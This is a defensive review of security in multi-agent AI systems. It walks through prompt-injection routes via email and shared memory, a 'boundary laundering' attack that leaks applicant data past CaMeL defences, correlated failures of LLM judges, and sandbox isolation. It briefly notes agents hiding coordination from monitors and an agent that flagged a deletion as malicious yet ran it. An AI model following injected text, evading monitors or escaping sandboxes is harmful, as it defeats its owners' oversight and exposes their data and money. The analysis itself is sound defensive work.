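# Combining the defences of individual AI agents into system-wide protection

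## Why agents that are each protected can fail together

Multi-agent security is the study of how to protect AI agents that work on one another's output. Engineers have several ways to protect a single agent, but once agents exchange messages, keep shared notes and hand each other tasks, harm can travel along paths that none of those protections covers.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, define an agent by a loop. A large language model plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the result and goes round again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it as new text. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its owner. (Research papers often write "principal",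 some of them meaning the owner and others the agent itself.)

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, uses this definition, which does not depend on the number of models. Three agents that run on one model form a multi-agent system if each is a separate participant that the others can address, but a program that samples one model fifty times and keeps the most common answer is not a multi-agent system. Under the definition Reid and colleagues use, two agents that read and write the same folder also count, even if they don't talk to each other.

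### Local defences and the standards that connect agents

A local defence monitors and controls one agent, one message or one tool call. A sandbox limits the files, networks and tools an agent can reach. A message filter inspects incoming and outgoing text and blocks or rewrites whatever looks dangerous. A permission list names the actions an agent may take, often with a limit, such as a maximum spend. Many of these defences exist because of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most defensive work targets injection and that most of the systems studied still have a single agent.

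System-level measures monitor or control the relations among agents: which agents may communicate with each other, whose authority passes along with a task, and when all of them must stop.

Two open standards now govern many of the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how agents find one another, delegate tasks and return results. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send the agent work without a human in between. The first stable version, of March 2026, added signatures to the cards so that a recipient can verify whose they are, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open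 agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, which already hosted MCP, took in A2A in August 2026 (also reported in Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

Both standards have been getting stricter about identity. In the MCP version released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request carries the identity of the program that sent it, whereas earlier versions relied on a session the two sides had already opened. This helps against impostors but does much less to stop an honest agent from passing on false information, because a valid signature proves who sent a message but not where the sender got the information.

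### A payment that every check allows

A hypothetical firm automates its purchasing with three agents. A reader reads emails from suppliers, a planner decides what to order, and a buyer can pay up to $5,000 per order. All three write to one shared memory. Each part has its own protection. The reader works in a sandbox with no access to money. A filter scans incoming mail for injected commands. The buyer's permission list caps its payments and lets it accept instructions only from the planner.

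An attacker writes to the firm in the name of a regular supplier. The email gives a new bank account, asks the firm to use it from now on, and mentions that the price of a certain part goes up on Friday. It contains nothing addressed to an AI and looks like any honest supplier's email, so the filter lets it through. The reader does its job and stores a note in the firm's memory with the account number and the date of the price rise, but with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. The next morning, the planner finds the note, sees that stock of the part is a little low, and sends the buyer an order for $4,800 with the new account number. The buyer confirms that the order came from the planner and is below $5,000, so it sends the money to the attacker.

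The buyer could have stopped this payment locally by checking the bank account against an approved list, and a sensible firm would keep one. But a dishonest supplier whose account is already on the list could use the same path to sell the firm parts it doesn't need, by inventing a shortage. In both cases, the agents begin to treat an outsider's claim as something the firm itself knows somewhere between the inbox and the payment, and no local check covers that step.

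### Why security does not compose

A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that security among interacting agents is non-compositional, so individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The paper attributes this to information that agents keep from one another, networks that magnify small disturbances, abilities and goals that appear only in the combined system, and shared state.

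Yang and colleagues describe the mechanics more concretely, and their account fits the purchasing firm well. Messages spread influence, so an attacker who can reach only the reader can still steer the buyer. Shared memory preserves that influence, so the note based on the fraudulent email remains even if someone deletes the email. Delegation moves authority, so the attacker can use the buyer's $5,000 limit through the planner, even though neither the attacker nor the reader has the power to pay. Joint decisions can count the same evidence twice. If the firm adds a second planner and has the buyer pay only when both planners agree, both still read the same note.

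Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also make the stronger claim that agents can hide their coordination in messages so ordinary that an observer who reads every one cannot detect it. If so, more monitoring won't always help. They acknowledge their "anticipatory posture", meaning that they describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice.

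A worked counterexample gives stronger support to the basic claim that individually protected agents can fail together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) starts from CaMeL, a defence for single agents that uses two models. The first receives only the user's instruction and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call. The second has no tools and handles untrusted text, such as database contents. Injected text can change the values the program uses or determine which of its existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

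The researchers used CaMeL to protect each of three agents: an orchestrator that hands out tasks, an agent that queries a database of job applicants, and an agent that sends notifications by email or Slack. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the same data to an outside email address. This instruction did not change the programs that the database agent and the orchestrator wrote. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's instruction. The notification agent's planning model therefore followed the planted instruction and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this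 "boundary laundering". It leaked the data even though CaMeL worked as intended in all three agents.

The agents in this test had no rules about who may receive private data, so the test may make the attack look easier than it is. But such a rule probably would not have stopped the attack. The notification agent received the applicants' details as its user's own words, with no "private" label, so a rule that depends on that label would not have applied.

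Peters-Gill and colleagues also give a general result for systems in which agents call other agents as tools. It concerns control-flow integrity, which means that the sequence of tool calls stays within a plan that follows from the user's instruction and other trusted information. They assume, among other things, that for each tool of each agent, some request makes the agent call the tool and return what it finds. Under these assumptions, any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data violates control-flow integrity, even if every agent satisfies it alone. The result establishes only that some request makes a violation possible, and the requests people actually make may seldom do so.

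The measured rates suggest that agents that are each protected seldom fail together. On MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark that the same researchers built by extending a single-agent one, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with a joined version that keeps untrusted data apart from instructions at every handoff. The separate defences therefore removed about 98% of the successful attacks. They were also enough to stop OMNI-Leak, an older attack in which public data tricks a database agent into opening a private database, although that test had only five trials. These results suggest that local defences are worthwhile despite non-compositionality. However, they don't guarantee that the whole system is secure, and an average over a benchmark's attacks is weak evidence of how well they would hold up against an attacker who knows where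 the handoffs are and targets them.

### Harm that interaction leaves unchanged, amplifies or creates

A failure in a multi-agent system may be unrelated to having several agents. In the tests for *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such systems, one agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then carried it out. A lone agent could do the same. Yang and colleagues call an effect "inherited" when removing the relation between the agents leaves it largely unchanged, and they warn against counting such cases as evidence about interaction.

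Interaction between agents amplifies a harm when the harm could occur without it but becomes more likely, spreads further, lasts longer or has more serious consequences. For example, a false price in the purchasing firm's shared memory can mislead all three agents for as long as the entry stays there, whereas in the reader's private notes it would mislead only the reader. Other harms can occur only when agents interact. The fraudulent payment requires both the reader and the buyer, because the reader cannot pay and the buyer never sees an email. Yang and colleagues cite similar attacks, in which each fragment of a prompt is harmless but the assembled prompt is not.

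A tester can tell these cases apart by cutting the link between the agents, running the same attack again and comparing the results. This does not work for collusion or vote rigging, because an agent on its own has nobody to collude with and no group vote to rig. For these harms, the comparison has to keep the group together and vary something else.

Few experiments have compared the safety of agents working alone and together, and not all of them isolate the effect of working together. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) has the right design because it gives a hazardous task to a single agent and uses that agent's behaviour as the baseline for structures in which agents delegate. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that the same models fell for attacks more often inside a multi-agent framework than on their own. The researchers'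 conclusion that this loss of safety is a fundamental flaw of multi-agent systems seems too strong. A framework usually changes the prompts, roles and tools as well as the number of agents, and Yang and colleagues point out that when several of these change together, no one can tell which of them reduced safety.

### When several agents are safer than one

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), however, most attempts to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret failed. In one case an agent did reveal it, but the other two did not repeat it. In three further group-chat tests, called Banned-Word, Role-Play and No-Numbers, injections succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time, depending on the test and the prompt. But when the researchers attacked a lead agent with sub-agents over A2A, a prompt that had failed in all five trials succeeded in three of five once they repeated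 it up to fifteen times. These samples are tiny, so they show little more than that a leak does not always spread.

How the designer separates the agents also matters. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied teams of robots controlled by a language model, where an injection aimed at one robot could reach the others through the shared control software. Giving each robot a separate call to the model made the attacks less successful but did not stop them completely.

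Human organisations have long relied on separation of duties, under which no single person can both start and approve a consequential action, and Reid and colleagues think firms can extend it to agents. In the purchasing firm, a fourth agent that phoned the supplier on a number from an old contract before any change of bank account would have caught the fraud, because it would have had its own source of information. An approver that runs on the same model as the planner and reads the same memory adds much less protection, since one flaw can defeat both at once (a common-cause failure). According to Yang and colleagues, the same arrangement can raise or lower the risk, depending on the models, the roles and what is being protected, so they do not claim that interaction makes systems less secure in general.

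### Where the call for joined-up defences came from

The field got its name at *Multi-Agent Security*, a workshop that Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues ran on 16 December 2023 in New Orleans at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers complained in the call for papers, *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* (Mehta, 2023), that people in computer security, AI safety and policy had few places to share what they knew. Hammond (2023) gave a keynote there, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and previewed a report on the qualitatively different risks that arise when advanced agents interact.

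Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures by the agents' goals in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The report, published in February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, also lists seven risk factors, including security, network effects and feedback loops. Its most practical criticism is that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to deal with one another.

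Research agendas followed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set out open problems ranging from protocol design to containment and governance. Shahriar and colleagues describe earlier studies of sandboxes and communication protocols as confined to their own subsystems, and aim at "connecting these isolated defenses into a broader ecosystem". *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) calls for research into how local interaction rules lead well-aligned agents into harmful collective behaviour. Yang and colleagues propose the defence contract, a common format for describing any defence, so that designers can see which paths a set of defences leaves open.

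How urgent this problem is depends on how many agents are linked, and accounts differ. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has an interest in promoting the A2A standard, reports that more than 150 organisations support it and that it is in production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that firms had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. One exception was coding tools that start several worker agents at once. A less obvious exception is that different employees' assistants interact through shared documents, calendars and code, whether or not anyone designed them as a system.

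## Tracing the routes of harm and what a set of defences covers

Agents can become connected without anyone planning it, so a firm can run a multi-agent system without having a diagram of it. The first job of a designer or assessor is to draw one, before choosing any defences. The diagram has to show every route, meaning every chain of steps by which a harmful influence could get from where it enters the system to where it does damage. The designer or assessor can then mark the defences on the routes to find the gaps.

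Yang and colleagues organise their review by where an attack starts, which transitions it crosses and what harm it causes. They keep these separate from the standing features of the system that make an attack easier or harder.

### An inventory of the system

The review lists eight standing features. Five of them make up most of a first inventory: topology, shared state, authority, membership and oversight.

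Topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with which. In the purchasing firm, all mail arrives at the reader, all money leaves through the buyer, and the planner sits between them. Suppose the reader can also message the planner directly when an email looks urgent. That link belongs in the drawing even if the reader uses it only once a month.

For shared state, the assessor needs to know who can read and write each store, how long entries last, and whether anyone can trace an entry to its source. The firm does badly here because its memory entries never expire and its notes don't record their provenance, meaning where the information came from and what happened to it on the way.

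Authority covers tool permissions, credentials, budgets and the right to delegate. Yang and colleagues point out that the authority an agent can reach through other agents matters too. The reader agent looks harmless in an inventory of what each agent holds, but it can reach $5,000 in two steps through other agents.

Membership is simple in a firm with three fixed agents, but harder where agents can start other agents, because a new agent may inherit its parent's memory and permissions, and somebody has to decide whether it should. Finally, oversight depends on who can observe what, and whether they can act on it. At the firm, no component watches the planner read a note that the reader wrote. A monitor that could see everything would fix that, but it would also gather the firm's sensitive data and its controls in one place.

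The other three features are how much context a message keeps when an agent summarises or forwards it, how the agents combine their views into a decision, and how independent the agents are of one another.

Timers are easy to overlook as a route of harm. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) uses the agent framework OpenClaw as its case study. OpenClaw's agents can run on a schedule as well as on request. A scheduled job can act on an old instruction when there is no new message for a filter to inspect.

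Dashboards are a poor source for the inventory. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an approval button labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that hides five tool calls, one of them a query over 50,000 customer records. The problem is worse with two agents, because each agent's panel lists its own tools and no screen shows the combined sequence. Configuration files and logs are less pleasant to read but more likely to be complete.

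### Six places where influence crosses a boundary

Yang and colleagues call the transitions in an attack "interfaces", and they distinguish six.

Admission is the point where a user, a new agent, a document, a supplier's email or other input enters the system from outside. An input can be safe when it enters and become harmful later, as it gains reach or authority.

Message transfer is the movement of information between agents already inside the system. The assessor wants to know whether the recipient can still tell who sent the message, where its content came from and what it was for.

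State propagation happens when something an agent writes down later affects another agent or task. A stored note can have an effect long after the exchange that produced it, whereas a message usually affects the recipient when it arrives.

Authority transfer and action covers both delegating a power and using one. Examples are the planner's order to the buyer and the buyer's call to the payment tool.

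Collective commitment turns several agents' outputs into one decision by a vote, a consensus or a judge. The purchasing firm has no such step as long as a single planner decides.

Detection and intervention covers the filters, monitors and stops. They belong on the map because attackers can target them too, and because each can act only on steps it can access and only before the damage becomes irreversible.

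The trace also needs to include the attacker's starting point, because it determines which defences are relevant. Yang and colleagues distinguish outsiders who control content or services, people with a legitimate user account, attackers who control one of the agents, and attackers who control shared infrastructure such as the memory store or the router. Someone who can edit the firm's memory store directly doesn't need to send an email, so the mail filter and the reader's sandbox offer no protection.

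### Two routes to one payment

Take the attacker from the purchasing example, who writes in a supplier's name with a new bank account.

On route A, the email says the price goes up tonight. The reader treats this as urgent and messages the planner, the planner places an order within the hour, and the buyer pays. The influence crosses admission, message transfer and authority transfer. This all happens quickly, the email is still in the inbox, and the message log connects it to the order. Blocking the reader's message would end the route.

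Route B is the original fraud with a longer delay. The planner finds the reader's note three weeks later, when stock runs low, and sends the buyer an order with the false account number. This route replaces message transfer with state propagation, so a filter on messages between the reader and the planner has nothing to inspect. Someone may have deleted the email by the time of the payment. Every later order to that supplier will use the same number, so one email can produce a series of payments.

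The two routes have the same first and last steps, so a defence at the inbox or at the payment could stop both, while a defence in the middle can stop only one. But a defence can lie on both routes without stopping either, as the mail filter does.

Yang and colleagues trace a published family of attacks the same way, from outside content through trusted agents to an agent that can run code or send email. Xu and Chen describe a similar progression, in which manipulated input leads to an unsafe action, then to contaminated state, and then to effects on outside systems. They find that many existing defences still address single components.

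### A contract for each defence

To put a defence on the map, an assessor has to know what it is supposed to achieve and under what conditions. Yang and colleagues propose a contract with five headings, which cover the route, or part of a route, that the defence should interrupt, what it can observe, what it can change and when, what has to remain trustworthy for it to work, and what recovery is possible if it fails. Here is the contract filled in for three of the purchasing firm's protections.

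| | Reader's sandbox | Filter on incoming mail | Buyer's payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target route | Misuse of files, networks or tools by the reader | Injected commands on their way from an email to the reader | Any order above $5,000, whatever its origin |
| Observation | The reader's requests for resources | The text of each email | The amount and sender of each order |
| Intervention | Refusal of the request | Blocking or rewriting before the reader gets the text | Refusal before the money leaves |
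| Trust | The sandbox software and the list of allowed resources | All mail passes through it, and dangerous mail looks dangerous | The planner's orders are the firm's own wishes |
| Recovery | A reset of the reader, but not of notes it has already written | Quarantine of the email, but not of notes based on it | None, beyond a cap on the loss from each order |

None of the routes that the three protections target involves a false statement travelling through the shared memory. This gap would be hard to find by testing the protections separately, because each one works.

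The problem is in the row on trust. The buyer relies on the planner's orders, the planner relies on the memory, and the memory accepts whatever the reader writes, which may be whatever a stranger has emailed. Each of these three assumptions looks reasonable on its own, but together they mean the firm trusts strangers with its bank details, which nobody there decided to do.

Writing out the contract also exposes a weakness in the payment limit, which applies to each order separately. Ten orders of $4,800 to the false account would cost the firm $48,000 without any order reaching the limit. A monthly cap for each supplier would be a simple improvement.

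The assumptions can also become false while the system runs. If the firm gives the planner its own mailbox, the assumption that all mail passes through the filter no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the filter. Yang and colleagues mention that changes in membership, routing, delegation and shared state can invalidate a defence in this way, so any such change is a reason to reread the contracts.

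Two defences with the same name can have very different contracts. An ordinary message filter reads one text at a time. *SAIGuard* (2026) also checks messages before delivery, but it models the agents and their links as a graph, simulates how the incoming message would spread, and compares the predicted state of the system with patterns learned from harmless runs. It observes much more than an ordinary filter, but it depends on those harmless runs resembling the system's present work. Suppliers do occasionally change bank accounts, so such a change could well fall within the normal pattern.

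### Four families of defence

The review sorts defences into four families by what they control, and a system may use several at once.

Controls on identity, policy and authority determine who may take part, what each agent may do and which powers are passed on with a task. The buyer's check on who sent an order is one of these controls, but it does not stop the fraud. A policy requiring a person's approval before any agent pays a new account would stop both route A and route B.

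Controls on trust and interaction structure change who can influence whom, or how much weight each agent's contribution gets in a joint decision. For example, the firm could remove the direct link from the reader to the planner. This would close route A but leave route B unchanged, and might send more traffic through the memory, since the reader would have no other way to pass things on.

Detection means looking for harmful influence during a run, attribution means trying to establish which agent it came from, and containment means isolating that agent or its messages. A monitor that covers the whole system may have only coarse logs, while one placed beside a single agent gets detail about a small part of the harm's route.

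Finally, controls on state, provenance and information flow determine what may enter the shared memory and which labels stay attached to it. Labelling the reader's note "unverified, from an email" would close route B if the buyer refused account numbers with that label. This works only if the label stays attached, and an agent can easily drop it when rewriting the note in its own words.

Yang and colleagues compare the families of defences and conclude that protecting one place does not close a route to harm, because an attack can enter by one mechanism, persist by another and gain authority by a third. Their table of which family addresses which attacks shows where a control might interrupt an attack, but they warn that it does not prove every route to the same harm is closed.

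They also conclude that a system can contain an attack without recovering from it. Suppose the firm notices the fraudulent payment and disconnects the reader. No more false notes arrive, but the next order for that part still goes to the attacker because the old note is still in memory. To recover, the firm has to find everything derived from the email, including copies in other notes and plans, and then check that the system is sound again. Yang and colleagues found fewer direct tests of recovery than of prevention or containment.

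These conclusions rest on a comparison of many papers, and Yang and colleagues say no single study demonstrates the long chains they describe, in which one harm leads to the next. The logic holds without such a study, because a route stays open until something on it stops the attack.

### The arithmetic of layers and routes

People who recommend several layers of defence usually reason that if an attack has to get past every check on a route, and the checks fail independently, its chance of success is the product of their miss rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and puts the chance that the whole stack fails at one in ten billion, which implies ten techniques. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends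 layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and proposes computing the same product, then correcting it wherever independence fails.

The product describes one route. With several routes, the attacker needs only one of them to be open. If the attacker tries them all and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that something gets through is

$$1 - \prod_r (1 - p_r)$$

where $p_r$ is the chance of success on route $r$.

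The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. On route A, the firm has two independent checks on what the reader sends the planner. Each misses 10% of attacks, so together they miss 1%. On route B, it has one check on new notes in the memory, which misses 30%. An attacker who tries both routes succeeds 1 − (0.99 × 0.70) = 30.7% of the time.

Now the firm can afford one more check that misses 10%.

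| Where the new check goes | Route A lets through | Route B lets through | An attacker who tries both succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Route A | 0.1% | 30% | 30.07% |
| Route B | 1% | 3% | 3.97% |

Putting the check on route A makes that route ten times safer but barely makes the firm safer. The same check on route B cuts the attacker's chances by almost nine-tenths. A team responsible only for messages could honestly report the tenfold improvement.

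A third option is to put the check at the buyer, where the routes meet again. There it applies to whatever has survived on either route, and about 3.1% gets through, a little better than on route B. It would also apply to any route not yet drawn that ends in a payment by the buyer. The drawback is that the check acts late, so if it fails, no later defence can stop the attacker from getting the money.

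The calculation assumes that success on one route is independent of success on the other, but this matters little here, because the total for the original system must lie between 30% and 31% however the two are related. The calculation also assumes that the checks on a single route are independent of each other, and that assumption does matter.

### When checks fail for the same reason

Three checks that each miss 10% let through 0.1% if they are independent. Suppose instead that a fifth of each check's failures have a cause that defeats all three together, such as a style of email that their common model takes for harmless. Then 2% of attacks pass all three for that reason alone. Each check also misses 8% for reasons of its own, and all three do so at once in about 0.05% of cases. The total is about 2.05%, some twenty times the independent figure. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

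This is a common-cause failure, and reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Adding more checks with the same weakness barely helps. A fourth check brings the total down to 2.004%, and no number of further ones will get it below 2%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) measures whether real checks on agents fail on the same actions. It uses 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as a command that deletes a database, and 560 of them should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The other four were language models, each asked to judge the action.

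The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions that should be blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 1.4% of actions missed by both, close to the actual 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected rate is 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, nearly five times as much. In the simple model above, that corresponds to a shared fraction of almost a half, compared with a fifth in the illustration.

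To compare such pairs, the paper converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent checks, $n = \ln P / \ln g$, where $P$ is the share of cases that every check misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent checks score 2. If referring an action to a human counts as a miss, pairs of judges scored 1.22 to 1.44, and the patterns paired with one judge scored 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together scored 1.65, less than the patterns paired with any single judge.

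Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek scored 1.26 as a pair, no better than judges from the same company. Some of the overlap must come from actions that are hard for any judge to assess, but the paper could not determine how much. Its estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how it measured difficulty and counted misses.

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also reports a recent study by Nogueira and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, of code from twelve language models on 224 problems. In that study, a majority vote of five implementations achieved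 less than half of the reliability that independent failures would have given.

A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When Chenglin Yang extended the patterns with rules for cloud services, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through. The basic patterns caught 86 actions that sets of three judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. These figures are totals over the four possible sets of three, and they again count referrals as misses.

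The experiment does not show that a list of text patterns makes an agent safe. The patterns missed 53% of a set of actions from cloud administration and similar fields they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the failures of patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The paper claims only that it found no link between the failures of patterns and judges, not that none exists. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

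Despite those limits, the result is useful to the purchasing firm. If its mail filter and a future approval agent both run on language models, the firm should count them as roughly one and a third checks. A fixed list of approved bank accounts would probably add more protection than a more capable second judge, because it works by a different mechanism.

### Where limited effort should go

Every check costs money, takes time and blocks some legitimate work by mistake. Based on the arithmetic, the weakest route is probably the best one to spend on first. Identifying it requires knowing both how much damage false content on each channel would cause and how easily an attacker could put it there.

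The first can be measured by experiment. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, took multi-agent workflows, corrupted one channel at a time by replacing its messages with plausible falsehoods, let everything else run normally and counted the tasks that went wrong. Their main test was a customer-service team of five agents that decides on refunds, exchanges and repairs, in which each agent has only the records its role requires. The worst fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. (Most of these networks are small, so a fifth of the channels is often just one or two.)

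Attack success depended heavily on the shape of the network. In the customer-service task, attacks on a single channel succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents stood in a chain, and about 10% when every agent could talk to every other. More connections gave the agents more chances to notice a contradiction. When all the agents debated the same question, the average success rate was only about 7% even in the most vulnerable layout. The purchasing firm resembles the worst case, a chain in which only one agent has read the email.

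The MESA method looks for dangerous channels without attacking the system first, ranking them by the average of eight measures. Six are calculated from a diagram of which agents talk to each other, and include how many of the shortest connections between agents pass through a channel and whether there is a way round it. The other two come from harmless test runs, in which the researchers remove a channel or replace its messages with empty filler and observe how much the results suffer. Guarding the top fifth of channels by the full ranking covered 42.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 24.9% using the diagram alone and 22.0% for channels picked at random. The diagram, where many security reviews stop, is therefore a poor guide to which channels the work depends on.

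Li and colleagues then put a real detector on the channels, one that tests whether a message's claims agree with the recipient's other evidence.

| Channels with a detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| A fifth, chosen by the ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding a fifth of the channels worked almost as well as guarding all of them, and did less harm to ordinary work. But the last row also shows that two-thirds of the attacks succeeded even with a detector on every channel. Better placement can remove the need for detectors on most channels, but it can't make up for a detector that misses most of the attacks it reads.

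Attackers can also learn which channels a fixed placement protects. In a test where the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew the ranking but not which channels were protected, and 58.3% of the time when the attacker knew both. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run lowered the second rate to 47.8%, but gave slightly weaker protection against the attacker who knew only the ranking.

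Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace this kind of randomising to security games, models in which a defender commits to a random schedule and an attacker who has studied the schedule picks the best response. Los Angeles International Airport used one, called ARMOR. In the agent experiment, random placement helped modestly, but nearly half of the informed attacks still worked. It is a reasonable addition for a firm that already has a good detector but too few resources to run it everywhere.

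The other quantity, reachability, changes the priorities again. Corrupting the channels between internal agents did the most damage, with a success rate near 70% in a ring-shaped network, but an attacker would first have to compromise an agent or intercept its messages. Attacks through channels that outsiders could influence more easily had success rates of 5–18%. Among those channels, reports from the database agent were more dangerous than messages from the agent that talks to customers, because the other agents treated database reports as fact and were more sceptical of customers. This is route B in another setting, and it suggests that the purchasing firm should address the shared memory before the reader's direct messages.

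When Li and colleagues allowed the attacker only the reachable channels, the ranking helped less. Protection cut successful attacks from 16.3% to 10.4% in a network built around one central agent, but it made no measurable difference in three of the other layouts, where rates were already 4–5%. All the tests of ranking and protection used small open-weight models, with the same model running every agent in a system, so the exact percentages should not be applied to systems built on the strongest current models. The unevenness among channels seems more likely to apply, since it comes largely from which agents have which information.

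Language models can give limited help in choosing controls. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude a graph of the steps in an attack and a budget, and asked each for the set of controls that would best keep the attacker from the goal. Their answers were close to the best possible on the four smallest graphs but fell clearly short of it on larger ones, so an optimisation program is the better tool for larger systems.

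### Systems that nobody can map completely

The serious objection to all this is that it requires a map of the system, and many systems of agents have no stable map. Agents join and leave, start sub-agents, find new partners through published cards and choose at run time whom to ask. The MESA ranking needs a declared workflow with channels that persist between runs, and Li and colleagues leave improvised routes to future work. Existing evaluations aren't much help either, since nearly all the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues examined keep the set of agents fixed.

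Changing membership can also undermine guarantees that look precise. A classical result on faulty networks holds only if fewer than a third of the members are malicious. Two bad agents among seven meet that condition. But if the system lets one of them start a copy of itself, three of the eight agents are bad and the guarantee no longer holds, even though no new attacker has entered from outside. Yang and colleagues therefore regard claims about what fraction of bad agents a system can tolerate as incomplete until the system's rules specify who counts as a member and what a new agent inherits.

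Widening the map makes it even harder to complete. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want it to include anything that can affect the agents, such as a poisoned model update or a phishing email to one of the developers. They are right that attackers will use such openings. But a map with that scope has no clear boundary, and an assessor who waits until it is finished will never get to the defences.

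Nguyen and colleagues listed 193 threats to multi-agent systems in nine categories and scored sixteen published security frameworks against them. No framework covered a majority of the threats in any category. The list began as about 1,700 suggestions from a generative model, which an expert then reviewed, so the exact counts mean little. Still, a firm that works through only one framework is probably not covered.

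The most practical way to map the routes is to work backwards from the harm. An open system may have countless routes in, but a firm usually fears only a few actions: paying money, deleting data, sending private records outside and changing permissions. An assessor can start with each action, list every agent and credential able to trigger it, and ask what each relies on when doing so. At the purchasing firm, the assessor would start at the buyer and reach the unlabelled note in two steps, without having to imagine the email. Working backwards is also a reason to place checks directly before the dangerous action, since those checks don't depend on knowing the route. The method fails where harm has no single final action, as when agents gradually push up a market price or leak a secret in harmless-looking pieces.

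The map has to be updated as parts of the system change. Yang and colleagues want threat models to track, as a system runs, which agents belong to it, how they communicate, where stored information came from and what authority the agents can reach. Li and colleagues suggest scoring reusable types of route, so that a new agent in a familiar role starts with an existing risk estimate. Neither proposal has much evidence yet. Until one does, a figure such as 3.97% applies only to the mapped routes, and an unmapped route may have no check on it.

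## From separate sandboxes to a boundary around the whole system

Sandboxing is the most common defence for agents, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Ring-0 by Default*, so an assessor who has mapped the routes will often find sandboxes already in place. Sandboxes can be built with several technologies, which differ in what an agent would have to break to get out and in how much they slow the agent down.

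### What each kind of sandbox isolates

A program reaches files, networks and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but every container on a machine uses the same kernel, so one flaw in it can let an agent out of its container. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, therefore calls for stronger isolation whenever an agent runs generated code.

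System-call filtering restricts which requests a program may make to the kernel. *Sandlock* (2026) uses kernel features of this kind to give each stage of a job its own limits, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. Setting up a container or virtual machine can be excessive for a script that runs for only 50 milliseconds. But the permitted requests still go to the real kernel. gVisor offers stronger protection by putting a substitute kernel in between, so the program has much less contact with the real one. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added about 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20–40%. These delays hardly matter for an agent that waits 500–3,000 milliseconds for each answer from its model, but they could matter for one that mostly compiles software.

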